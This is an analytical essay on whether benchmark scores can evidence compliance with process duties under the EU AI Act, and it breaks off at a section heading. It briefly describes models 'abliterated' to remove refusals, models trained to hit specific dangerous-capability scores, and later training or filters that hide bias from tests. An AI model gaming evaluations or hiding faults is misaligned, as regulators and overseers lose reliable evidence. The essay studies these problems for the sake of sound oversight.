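# Behavioral Test Scores as Evidence for Process Obligations in AI Regulation

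## What behavioral tests measure and what process obligations require

Some provisions in laws and voluntary standards for artificial intelligence (AI) require the finished product to have a certain quality, such as an adequate level of accuracy. Many others require the developer to carry out an activity, such as examining training data for bias, running a risk management system, or writing documentation and keeping it current. Developers, vendors and researchers sometimes offer test scores as proof that a company has met either kind of requirement. A score records what a finished model wrote or did under test, so its value as proof of an activity depends on how much the model's behavior reveals about the developer's work.

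The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains many duties to carry out activities, and the one on copyright is a simple example of the difficulty. Article 53 applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. These are models usable across many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The company must "put in place a policy to comply with Union law on copyright", according to the official text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The policy must in particular cover how the company identifies and respects the notices by which copyright holders opt out of text and data mining, known as reservations of rights.

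Suppose a regulator asks about the policy and the company replies that, in a test, its model was given the opening lines of 500 books and reproduced the next passage of only two. (The numbers are invented, but benchmark suites for the Act do include tests of this sort.) A company that honored every opt-out could get that result, but so could a company with no policy that copied every book it found and then filtered the model's output. A bad result would also be inconclusive, because long passages from books circulate on other websites and can enter the training data of a company that follows its policy.

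### How a test produces a score

A behavioral test gives a model inputs and scores its outputs, without looking at how anyone made the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which allows comparison between models. To run one, the tester turns each item into a prompt, sends it to the model under chosen settings (how long the answer may be, how much randomness the model uses in picking words), collects the answer and applies the scoring rule. The rule may compare the answer with a stored key, or leave the judgment to a person or to another model. In the simplest case the tester then averages the item scores:

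S = [s(x₁, y₁) + s(x₂, y₂) + … + s(xₙ, yₙ)] / n

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ the model's output, s the scoring rule and n the number of items. In the book example, s equals 1 when the model reproduces the passage and 0 otherwise, so S = 2/500, or 0.4%. A company's conduct, such as a licensing decision or the deletion of a data set, affects S only if it changes the outputs yᵢ, so two companies with quite different practices can get the same S. The tester's choices also affect S. A longer excerpt from each book, or a rule that also counts near-copies, could raise it with no change to the model.

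A process obligation is a legal or voluntary duty to carry out, maintain or record an activity. An outcome obligation requires the finished system to have a particular property. A company that skips a required activity breaches a process obligation even if the system turns out well, but careful work does not prevent a breach of an outcome obligation if the system lacks the required property.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes between two kinds of methods for checking compliance. It uses "controls" for process-based assurance, such as governance structures and documentation practices, and "testing" for empirical evaluation of a system's behavior, performance or properties. The balance between the two varies a good deal by requirement. All seven methods listed for human oversight are controls, while five of the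 seven listed for technical robustness are tests. Even some of those five check what the developer did. The entry for stress testing, for example, directs the assessor to find out whether the system has been put through extreme loads or edge cases.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. The Act puts its heaviest duties on two groups of providers. Articles 9 to 17 cover providers of high-risk AI systems. Most of these systems are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and biometric identification, or form part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Articles 53 and 55 cover providers of general-purpose models.

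The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amended wording of Articles 9, 11, 12 and 15 below comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, and that of Article 10 comes from the European Commission's *Article 10*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the operative words of Article 55. The entry for Article 17 paraphrases the summary in CMS's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide.

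| Article | Verb | Object | Process or property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9(1) | "established, implemented, documented and maintained" | A risk management system | Process |
| 9(6) and 9(8) | "tested" | The system, before it reaches the market | Process that consists of testing |
| 10(2) | "subject to data governance and management practices" | Training, validation and testing data sets | Process |
| 10(3) | "relevant, sufficiently representative" | The same data sets | Property of the data |
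| 11(1) | "drawn up", "kept up-to date" | Technical documentation | Process |
| 12(1) | "technically allow for" | Automatic recording of events (logs) | Property of the system |
| 15(1) | "achieve an appropriate level" | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Property of the system |
| 17 | Implement, maintain and document | A quality management system | Process |
| 53(1)(a) | "draw up and keep up-to-date" | Technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing process | Process |
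| 53(1)(c) | "put in place" | A copyright policy | Process |
| 53(1)(d) | "draw up and make publicly available" | A summary of the training content | Process |
| 55(1)(a) | "perform" | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Process that consists of testing |
| 55(1)(b) | "assess and mitigate" | Systemic risks | Process, with an outcome in view |

The articles' headings are a poor guide to this classification. The first paragraph of Article 12 requires a technical capability, although the article's title, "Record-keeping", sounds like an activity. The system must be able to log events over its lifetime, which an assessor can check by operating the system and looking at the log. A benchmark score for the quality of the system's answers is irrelevant to whether it can log events.

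#### Article 15: a property of the system

Tests are the natural evidence for accuracy and robustness, because the duty concerns how the system performs. Article 15(2) of the Act directs the Commission to encourage the development of "benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for these properties, and Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. But one good result is not enough to show compliance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level without setting a numerical threshold, so someone has to argue that the level reached suits the intended use. The system must also perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and a score obtained before release describes one version on one occasion.

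The Omnibus added a prohibition that also depends partly on a system's behavior. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned placing on the market systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system has some other intended purpose, the ban applies when such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Testers can establish whether an output is reproducible by trying to produce it. Test results also help determine whether the safeguards are adequate, since under the recitals (the explanatory preamble) they should demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. But the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, and a test before release cannot show whether it will.

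#### Articles 55 and 9: a duty to test

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose reach or possible harm could affect the whole EU. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that is under review.

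Providers of these models must evaluate them, so a report of the evaluation is part of performing the duty. The report proves that testing took place. A poor score can be good evidence of compliance with Article 55(1)(a), because the provider has to look for dangerous behavior and may well find some. An excellent score on an easy test may be evidence of a half-hearted search. The evaluation must also follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. An assessor would therefore need to know, besides the score, what the testers tried, which tools they used, and what they wrote down. Article 55(1)(b) then requires the provider to assess and mitigate the risks. A second round of tests can support a claim that a mitigation worked, but it doesn't show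 that the provider considered the other risks. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists two further duties for these providers: tracking and reporting serious incidents, which is a process, and ensuring adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which is closer to a property.

Article 9 also requires providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they must set both before testing. A provider that runs twenty benchmarks, picks the three with the best results and declares a threshold just below them has not complied with Article 9(8), even if the scores are accurate. Only a dated record of the choice of metrics would show whether the provider made it before testing.

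Article 9(6) contains the wording most favorable to using scores more widely. It requires testing to ensure that systems perform consistently and "that they are in compliance with the requirements set out in this Section". The more workable reading is that testing verifies the requirements that have observable effects, and that a provider who learns of a failure through testing must fix it. Because the section runs from Article 8 to Article 15, a provider might argue that a successful test also covers data governance and documentation. The Omnibus lends this some support, since its new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world trials of AI in certain products, including machinery, to verify conformity with Articles 8 to 15. But testing a system cannot show that its provider wrote the technical documentation before release, and Article 11 assigns the task of demonstrating compliance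 to that documentation.

#### Article 10: duties to examine data and requirements on the data

Article 10 contains both kinds of obligation. Its second paragraph lists practices the provider must follow, including attending to the origin of the data, assessing whether the data sets are suitable and sufficient, carrying out an "examination in view of possible biases", and taking appropriate measures against any biases found. Its third paragraph requires the data sets themselves to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

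A provider can satisfy one paragraph and fail the other. It might examine its data thoroughly, record that older applicants are badly underrepresented, and ship the system anyway. Or it might buy a data set that happens to be representative and never examine it. A fairness test on the finished model does not directly show compliance with either paragraph, though a skewed result may be a reason to investigate. Evidence of the practices in the second paragraph comes from records and staff recollections, while checking the third requires analyzing the data. The Omnibus moved a related rule from Article 10 into a new Article 4a, which permits providers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where bias detection strictly requires it. One condition, which a test result cannot meet, is that the provider's records state why the processing was strictly necessary and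 why other data would not suffice.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the high-risk duties, which the Act had scheduled for August 2026 and August 2027.

| Duties | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
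|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55, for models new to the market since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | In application |
| Articles 53 and 55, for older models | 2 August 2025, with time to comply until 2 August 2027 | Transitional period |
| Fines on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Available |
| Articles 9 to 17, for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in application |
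| Articles 9 to 17, for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in application |

The duties that now apply are therefore those on general-purpose models, and most of these are process obligations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the August 2025 start date, and Sorena's *GPAI and foundation model obligations* describes the extra time for older models. Under the Act's original timetable, as Serban and colleagues describe it, the penalty rules in Articles 99 and 100 started in August 2025, but Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, started with the remainder of the Act on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change that date. For the first year, then, providers had duties under Articles 53 and 55 that the AI Office, the Commission body in charge of these models, could not enforce with fines.

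The recitals of the Omnibus attribute the delay for high-risk systems to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling it without new obligations as long as the design does not change. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

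### Who judges compliance

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or system meets its legal requirements. The Act requires it only for high-risk systems, and Serban and colleagues describe two routes. The provider assesses its own system under Annex VI, or a notified body, which is an independent organization designated by a member state, assesses it under Annex VII. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III uses currently assessed by a notified body, so the provider of a recruitment tool makes the first assessment of its own risk management. For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. That law may also let the provider do without an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards that bring a legal presumption of conformity.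 Assessment of these products includes the quality management system, and therefore covers the provider's organization as well as the product.

National market surveillance authorities supervise systems after they reach the market, with exceptions that the Omnibus widened. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. If a high-risk system it supervises needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment, which it must entrust to notified bodies.

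These bodies can ask for more than scores. Article 11 requires documentation that gives authorities and notified bodies the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form", though small companies may use a shorter version. According to CMS, providers must also hand over logs on request and keep their technical documentation for ten years. During an inspection, AI Office staff may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy "books, data and other records", and question employees. The AI Office may also order a company to preserve data and documents and to give access to the AI system itself, which would let officials run their own tests. A company that refuses to cooperate risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

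Those inspection powers concern AI systems. General-purpose models undergo no conformity assessment, but Article 53 requires their providers to give the AI Office technical documentation on request and to cooperate with the Commission. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request information on their behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers may demonstrate compliance through a code of practice, which is a voluntary set of commitments. Those who follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 53 does not list acceptable means. A provider could submit its model's low rate of reproducing books, and the Commission would have to decide whether that rate is evidence that the provider has a copyright policy.

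## Construct validity and the step from a score to a compliance claim

Psychologists cannot observe a student's anxiety directly, so they give a test and interpret the score. The Commission has a similar problem when it receives the rate at which a model reproduces book passages and has to judge from it whether the company has a copyright policy. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. They call the attribute that a score is supposed to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of that construct.

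### Where the idea comes from

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Some uses of tests don't need a construct. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can compare their scores with a criterion, such as later job performance. If the two agree, the employer can use the test without knowing what attribute it measures. Construct validation becomes necessary when no available criterion fully captures the attribute being tested.

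Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation until someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl then add that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations count against the ambition interpretation, and this helps the case for anxiety because an interpretation gains support when its own predictions come true and its rivals' predictions fail.

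The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. The professional standards for testing in the United States take the same position. Shepard (2016) explains in *Evaluating test validity* that the standards' definition treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Scores on a reading test might be valid for deciding which pupils need help but invalid for judging their teachers.

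Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes out every inference between the test responses and the final claim, and the assumptions behind each one. Validation means checking whether the argument is complete and coherent and whether the assumptions are plausible.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough for validity. Children's vocabulary scores correlate with their shoe sizes because both increase with age, but shoe size does not cause the scores, so a vocabulary test is not a valid measure of it.

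### The compliance argument

Kane's procedure is a convenient way to examine the claim that a test score proves compliance with a process obligation. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model scored S on the test.
2. S reflects a stable behavioral property of the model.
3. That property results from the process the law requires.
4. No other process would plausibly have yielded it.
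5. So the provider carried out the required process.

### Premise 1: the model scored S

Even the score itself can be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviews tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and cites a case in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no statistic for how much raters agreed beyond chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the field. Outsiders often can't check results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) reports that an analysis of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks found only four with scripts for replicating the results.

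A provider can answer most of this by publishing its prompts, settings and scoring rule, repeating the test, and letting the regulator run it too. It can also report sampling error. In the invented test of 500 books, the rate of 0.4% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 1.4% if the books are a random sample. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark articles it reviewed. Still, these steps take little effort and are well understood, and premise 1 is the easiest of the four to establish.

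### Premise 2: the score reflects a stable property of the model

#### What benchmark developers define and sample

A benchmark developer has to define a property before measuring it. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from six leading conferences, each introducing a language-model benchmark. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. About half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers' judgments were only moderately consistent. On 46 articles that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

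Safety benchmarks are no better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 38% explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, external regulations or societal standards. Some 68% relied on isolated, single-turn interactions, in which the test ends after the model answers one prompt, although people usually have longer conversations with chatbots. And 79% used pass/fail proportions as their main or only measure, which ignores how severe each failure is. Yu and colleagues call this a proxy of a proxy, because a set of prompts represents safety and a number represents the model's answers to those prompts. Halving a toxicity score need not halve users' exposure to harm. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

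Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024. They identified nine problems with benchmarks, including weak construct validity. In one example, an image classifier appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to detect chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition and which were visible in many of the positive training images. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed those images. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that quantitative benchmarking is "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) provide" the assurances policy makers want. Their views are not the Commission's official position. Because they selected studies that criticize benchmarks, their review shows the range of known problems but not how common each one is.

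#### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order, and each should agree less with benchmarks that measure something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared the rankings on the rest. Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and for bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection, the correlations were frequently near or below zero. Sharing a scoring format mattered more than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate.

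One result from Desai and colleagues bears directly on the duty to examine data for bias. BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A typical item says that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15 in average correlation, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23). They did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. They also caution that benchmarks for a concept such as bias may agree weakly without being badly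 constructed, because the concept may have several separate parts.

#### How much depends on the scorer

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated each benchmark's questions from its scoring method. They took five safety benchmarks that all derive their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, and scored the answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five benchmarks' methods, giving 25 combinations. Each of thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and every method scored that same answer, so differences between the methods' scores could not come from the model.

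Those differences were large. The scorer from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, marked 97.4% of answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the scorer from JailbreakBench marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Across the study, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models. They describe scores as "protocol-dependent measurements rather than intrinsic model properties", which comes close to denying premise 2.

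They also checked whether scores for the same type of harm agreed more across benchmarks than scores for different types agreed within one benchmark. Four of ten harm categories passed, all by small margins. Fraud did best, at 0.842 across benchmarks against 0.813 within one. For privacy the figures were 0.290 and 0.685, so a model's privacy ranking depended mainly on which benchmark the tester used.

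#### Whether there is one attribute to measure

Borsboom's condition requires the attribute to exist. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether models have a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, using published results from HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks. Four of the suite's data sets might measure this tendency, but in three of them almost every model passed almost every item, leaving too little variation to analyze. Such saturation is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

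The remaining data set, HarmBench, gave Stewart and colleagues results for 81 models on 398 items. If one tendency explains the results, a statistical model with one ability per language model should predict them well:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the language model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models, and σ converts the result into a probability. Stewart and colleagues fitted this formula and several variants to part of the data and predicted the rest. The best variant with a single θ had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 in a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

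Ability on direct requests and ability on contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but copyright ability correlated at only 0.451 with the first and 0.603 with the second. Stewart and colleagues' explanation is that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what the model memorized in training, and little on whether it recognizes a harmful request. But separating direct from contextual requests still improved prediction after they removed the copyright items. The findings apply to these 81 models and to HELM's scoring method, which uses two language models as judges.

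#### A narrower claim

A defender of premise 2 can accept all these findings and make a narrower claim. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the safest and least safe models kept much the same rank under most combinations of prompts and scorers, and that most of the instability was in the middle of the ranking. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, agreed far better with other tests of excessive refusal than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. A provider could therefore drop the claim that its model is "safe" or "unbiased" and state, for example, how often, under a named scoring method, the model helps with requests for fraud. With enough care, premise 2 can be true of such a narrow property, but the compliance argument can still fail because the later premises concern the provider.

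### Premise 3: the property results from the required process

"The provider examined its data" is a claim about the provider's past conduct, so nothing that happens to the model afterward can change whether it is true.

A score reflects a provider's conduct only where that conduct changed the model's outputs, and some required conduct doesn't change them. If a provider examines its training data and finds no problem, or finds a serious one and ignores it, the model is the same as it would have been without the examination. No behavioral test could then detect that the examination took place. In these cases, differences in conduct don't cause differences in scores, so Borsboom's condition isn't met, however good the test is.

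Premise 3 is more plausible where a process has a large and regular effect on behavior. Three of the models that Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested were "abliterated", or altered to suppress refusals. Two of them were among the four least safe models in every ranking. If a law required providers to train their models to refuse certain requests, consistent refusals would be reasonable evidence that some such training had taken place. The duties to examine data, manage risks and keep records are much less closely connected to behavior.

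#### Two developers with the same result

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell software that recommends job applicants for interview. Both train their models on the same record of past hiring decisions, in which employers favored men for engineering jobs. Alder examines the data, as Article 10 of the AI Act will require for such systems from December 2027. It finds the pattern, records it, and reweights the examples before training. Birch trains its model without examining the data, discovers in testing that men receive higher scores, and removes the gap by adjusting the model's output.

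An independent laboratory then tests both products with 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for a male or female name. Each product makes the same recommendation for both CVs in 980 pairs. If the test is perfectly valid and both products treat men and women alike, premises 1 and 2 are true of both companies, but premise 3 is true only of Alder, and Birch has not met the duty to examine its data. Testing more CVs wouldn't help the laboratory tell the companies apart, because it would only give a more precise measurement of a property that the two products share.

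If the hiring record had no bias, Alder would examine the data and change nothing, Birch would not examine it, and the two companies could even end up with identical models.

Birch's failure to examine the data can matter even if its applicants are treated fairly, because an examination can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. Alder might notice that the record contains hardly any applicants with foreign qualifications, which none of the laboratory's pairs varied, while Birch would have no occasion to notice this. The argument that fair treatment makes Birch's failure harmless is still a reasonable one about what the law should require, and it might succeed for an outcome obligation.

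### Premise 4: no other process would plausibly have yielded it

Birch's correction is one alternative route to a good score, and research on benchmarks shows others. BBQ accuracy closely tracks reasoning ability, so a provider might raise its score by switching to a stronger underlying model, without examining any data. A model may also have been trained on the test questions. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that a programming website had published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems published later. The likely reason is that the older problems and their answers were in its training data. Developers can also aim for a score deliberately. The same review describes researchers who trained models to reach specific scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

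The best defense of premise 4 is to work out what each rival explanation predicts and test for it, as Cronbach and Meehl do with academic ambition. New, unpublished items would expose a model that had memorized the old ones. Testing the model without its output filters or corrections would expose Birch. If the provider built on another company's model, testing that original would show whether it already behaved well. Each check the provider passes makes the required process a more plausible explanation. But no test of outputs can rule out that the provider bought well-balanced data and never examined it, because the resulting model could be identical to one from a provider that followed the required process.

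### Validating a score as an indicator of conduct

The most serious defense of behavioral evidence avoids premises 3 and 4 as stated. On Messick's and Kane's view, a score is valid for a particular use. It could be a useful indicator of past conduct without measuring that conduct in Borsboom's sense, just as the employer's block test could predict job performance without anyone knowing why. Researchers could then study developers whose processes are already known to settle whether a bias score indicates that a provider examined its data.

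Cronbach and Meehl describe a suitable design, the comparison of groups. Thurstone and Chave had checked a scale of attitudes toward the church by giving it to church members and to people who did not attend. Similar scores from the two groups would have cast serious doubt on the scale, though nobody expected a perfect separation, since some members have little enthusiasm for their church. An equivalent study here would compare developers who examined their training data with developers who did not.

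Researchers would first need to define the process precisely enough for an auditor to decide from records and interviews, without seeing the scores, whether a company had carried it out. The sample would have to include enough companies that had skipped the work, though such companies have little reason to volunteer. The companies that did the work and those that skipped it should have models of similar size and general ability, or the comparison might only show that richer companies both examine their data and build better models. The researchers would fix the test and its pass mark in advance, then report how often each group passed. Dividing the first group's pass rate by the second's gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pass is from a company that did the work than from one that did not.

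The small number of companies is an obstacle. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models, but their comparison of developers required at least eight models from each, and only OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11) had enough. Models from one company share training methods, so 21 of them provide far fewer than 21 independent observations of how companies behave. An experimenter could avoid the shortage by training pairs of models on the same raw data and having a team examine the data for one model in each pair. That would show whether the examination changes scores, but not how many real companies reach the same score in other ways.

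None of the benchmark studies by Bean, Yu, Desai, Khan, Stewart and their co-authors grouped developers by whether they had carried out a legally required process. The test of abliterated models comes closest to such a comparison, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell knew beforehand how those models differed from ordinary ones. But the known difference is a technical change that directly affects refusals, and three altered models provide little evidence about whether a company examined its data or kept its documentation current.

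A successful study would also need repeating, because a score that separated careful from careless developers one year might not do so the next. Once providers learn that a regulator accepts a certain score, they have a reason to pursue it in the easiest way. Ulurmak and Kurban's survey of 373 studies treats this as a general problem of measurement, in which optimizing for a proxy can expose a gap between the proxy and its target that was not apparent before.

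What such a study would establish is also disputed. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are different concerns, and that the word "validity" has confused them. On that view, a strong association between bias scores and data examinations could justify using the scores to decide which companies to inspect first, but it would not make a score a measurement of whether a particular company had examined its data.

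In psychology, a test can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first valued because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold and now trust over that sense. This can happen because temperature is distinct from the feeling of warmth, and a thermometer measures temperature better than the feeling does. A test of compliance with a process obligation cannot become more trustworthy than its criterion in this way, because the criterion, whether the activity took place, is itself what the law requires.

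## How far a passed test raises the odds that a process was followed

A regulator that cannot accept a passed test as proof can still ask how much more probable the pass makes compliance. The answer depends on how often companies pass when they have followed the required process and how often they pass when they have not. Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, combines those two rates with what the regulator believed beforehand:

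posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | process followed) / P(pass | process not followed)

The odds are the probability that the company followed the process divided by the probability that it did not, so a probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 70/30, or 2.33. Prior and posterior odds are the odds before and after the test result. P(pass | process followed) is the probability that a company passes if it followed the process. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which researchers would estimate by comparing careful and careless developers.

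### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that 70% of companies examine their training data as the law requires. Of those companies, 95% pass a certain bias test, and 85% of the other companies pass it too. These numbers are purely illustrative. For 1,000 companies they give the following results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined the data | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Did not examine the data | 255 | 45 | 300 |
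| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Of the 920 companies that pass, 665 examined their data, so a pass raises the probability from 70% to only about 72%. Of the 80 that fail, 35 examined their data, so a fail lowers the probability from 70% to about 44%. The formula gives the same answers. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, and a fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.15, or one third.

A pass changes the probability so little because most companies pass whether or not they followed the process. Even if every company that followed it passed, the ratio of the pass rates would be only 1/0.85, or 1.18. The failure rates of 5% and 15% differ by ten points, as the pass rates do, but one is three times the other, and the ratio determines how far a result shifts the odds. In this example passes are 11.5 times as common as fails, so a fail moves the probability 11.5 times as far as a pass does.

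A harder test can reverse the asymmetry and make a pass stronger evidence than a fail. If 50% of careful companies passed and only 5% of careless ones did, a pass would multiply the odds by ten and raise the probability from 70% to 96%. A fail would lower it only from 70% to 55%, since half of the careful companies would also fail. But a harder test helps only if companies pass because they followed the process. If larger models are the main reason companies pass the harder test, both pass rates fall together and the ratio may hardly change.

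At the other extreme is a test that every model passes, as happened with a privacy test in one benchmark suite for the AI Act. If companies always pass, whatever they did, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 70%. (If all the companies tested had in fact followed the process, the pass rate among companies that skip it would be unknown, and so would the ratio.)

The regulator also needs a prior. In an industry with a long history of inspections, past results can supply one. The duty to examine training data under Article 10 of the AI Act has no such history, because it does not apply yet. With a prior of 30%, a pass on the invented bias test raises the probability that the process was followed to 32%, and a fail lowers it to 12.5%. Two officials who start from different priors will reach different conclusions from the same test, but they can still agree on the likelihood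 ratio. When a provider offers a score as evidence, the regulator should therefore first ask for the two pass rates.

### What changes the ratio

A simple model helps to separate the causes of a weak ratio. Let f be the probability that a model ends up with a fault if its developer skips the process, and d the probability that the test detects the fault when it is there. Assume that following the process always prevents the fault and that the test never raises a false alarm. Careful companies then always pass, careless ones pass with probability 1 − fd, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is

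1 / (1 − fd)

| Chance of the fault if the process is skipped (f) | Chance that the test detects it (d) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass, from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1.01 | 70% |
| 10% | 100% | 1.11 | 72% |
| 50% | 20% | 1.11 | 72% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.67 | 80% |
| 90% | 100% | 10 | 96% |

#### Strength of the effect and rarity of the fault

If only one careless developer in ten has the fault, even a perfect test cannot raise the probability above 72%, because the other nine pass too. For a duty to keep documentation current, f is close to zero because neglecting the documents does not change the model. The assumption that the process always prevents the fault is also generous. If careful developers sometimes produce the fault too, their pass rate falls and the ratio moves closer to 1.

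In the model, a fail is conclusive, but real tests rarely justify that assumption. A careful company can fail because of a badly formatted prompt or a faulty scorer. If such false alarms are as common as genuine detections, a fail also becomes much weaker evidence.

#### Later training that hides the fault

A developer may train a model on skewed data and then train it to give even-handed answers to the kinds of questions used in bias tests. The skew may still affect other answers, but the later training makes the test less likely to detect it. An output filter has the same effect. In the table, a drop in d from 80% to 20% reduces the ratio from 1.67 to 1.11. Testing the model before the later training would restore some of the lost sensitivity, if the provider allowed it.

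#### Effort aimed at the test

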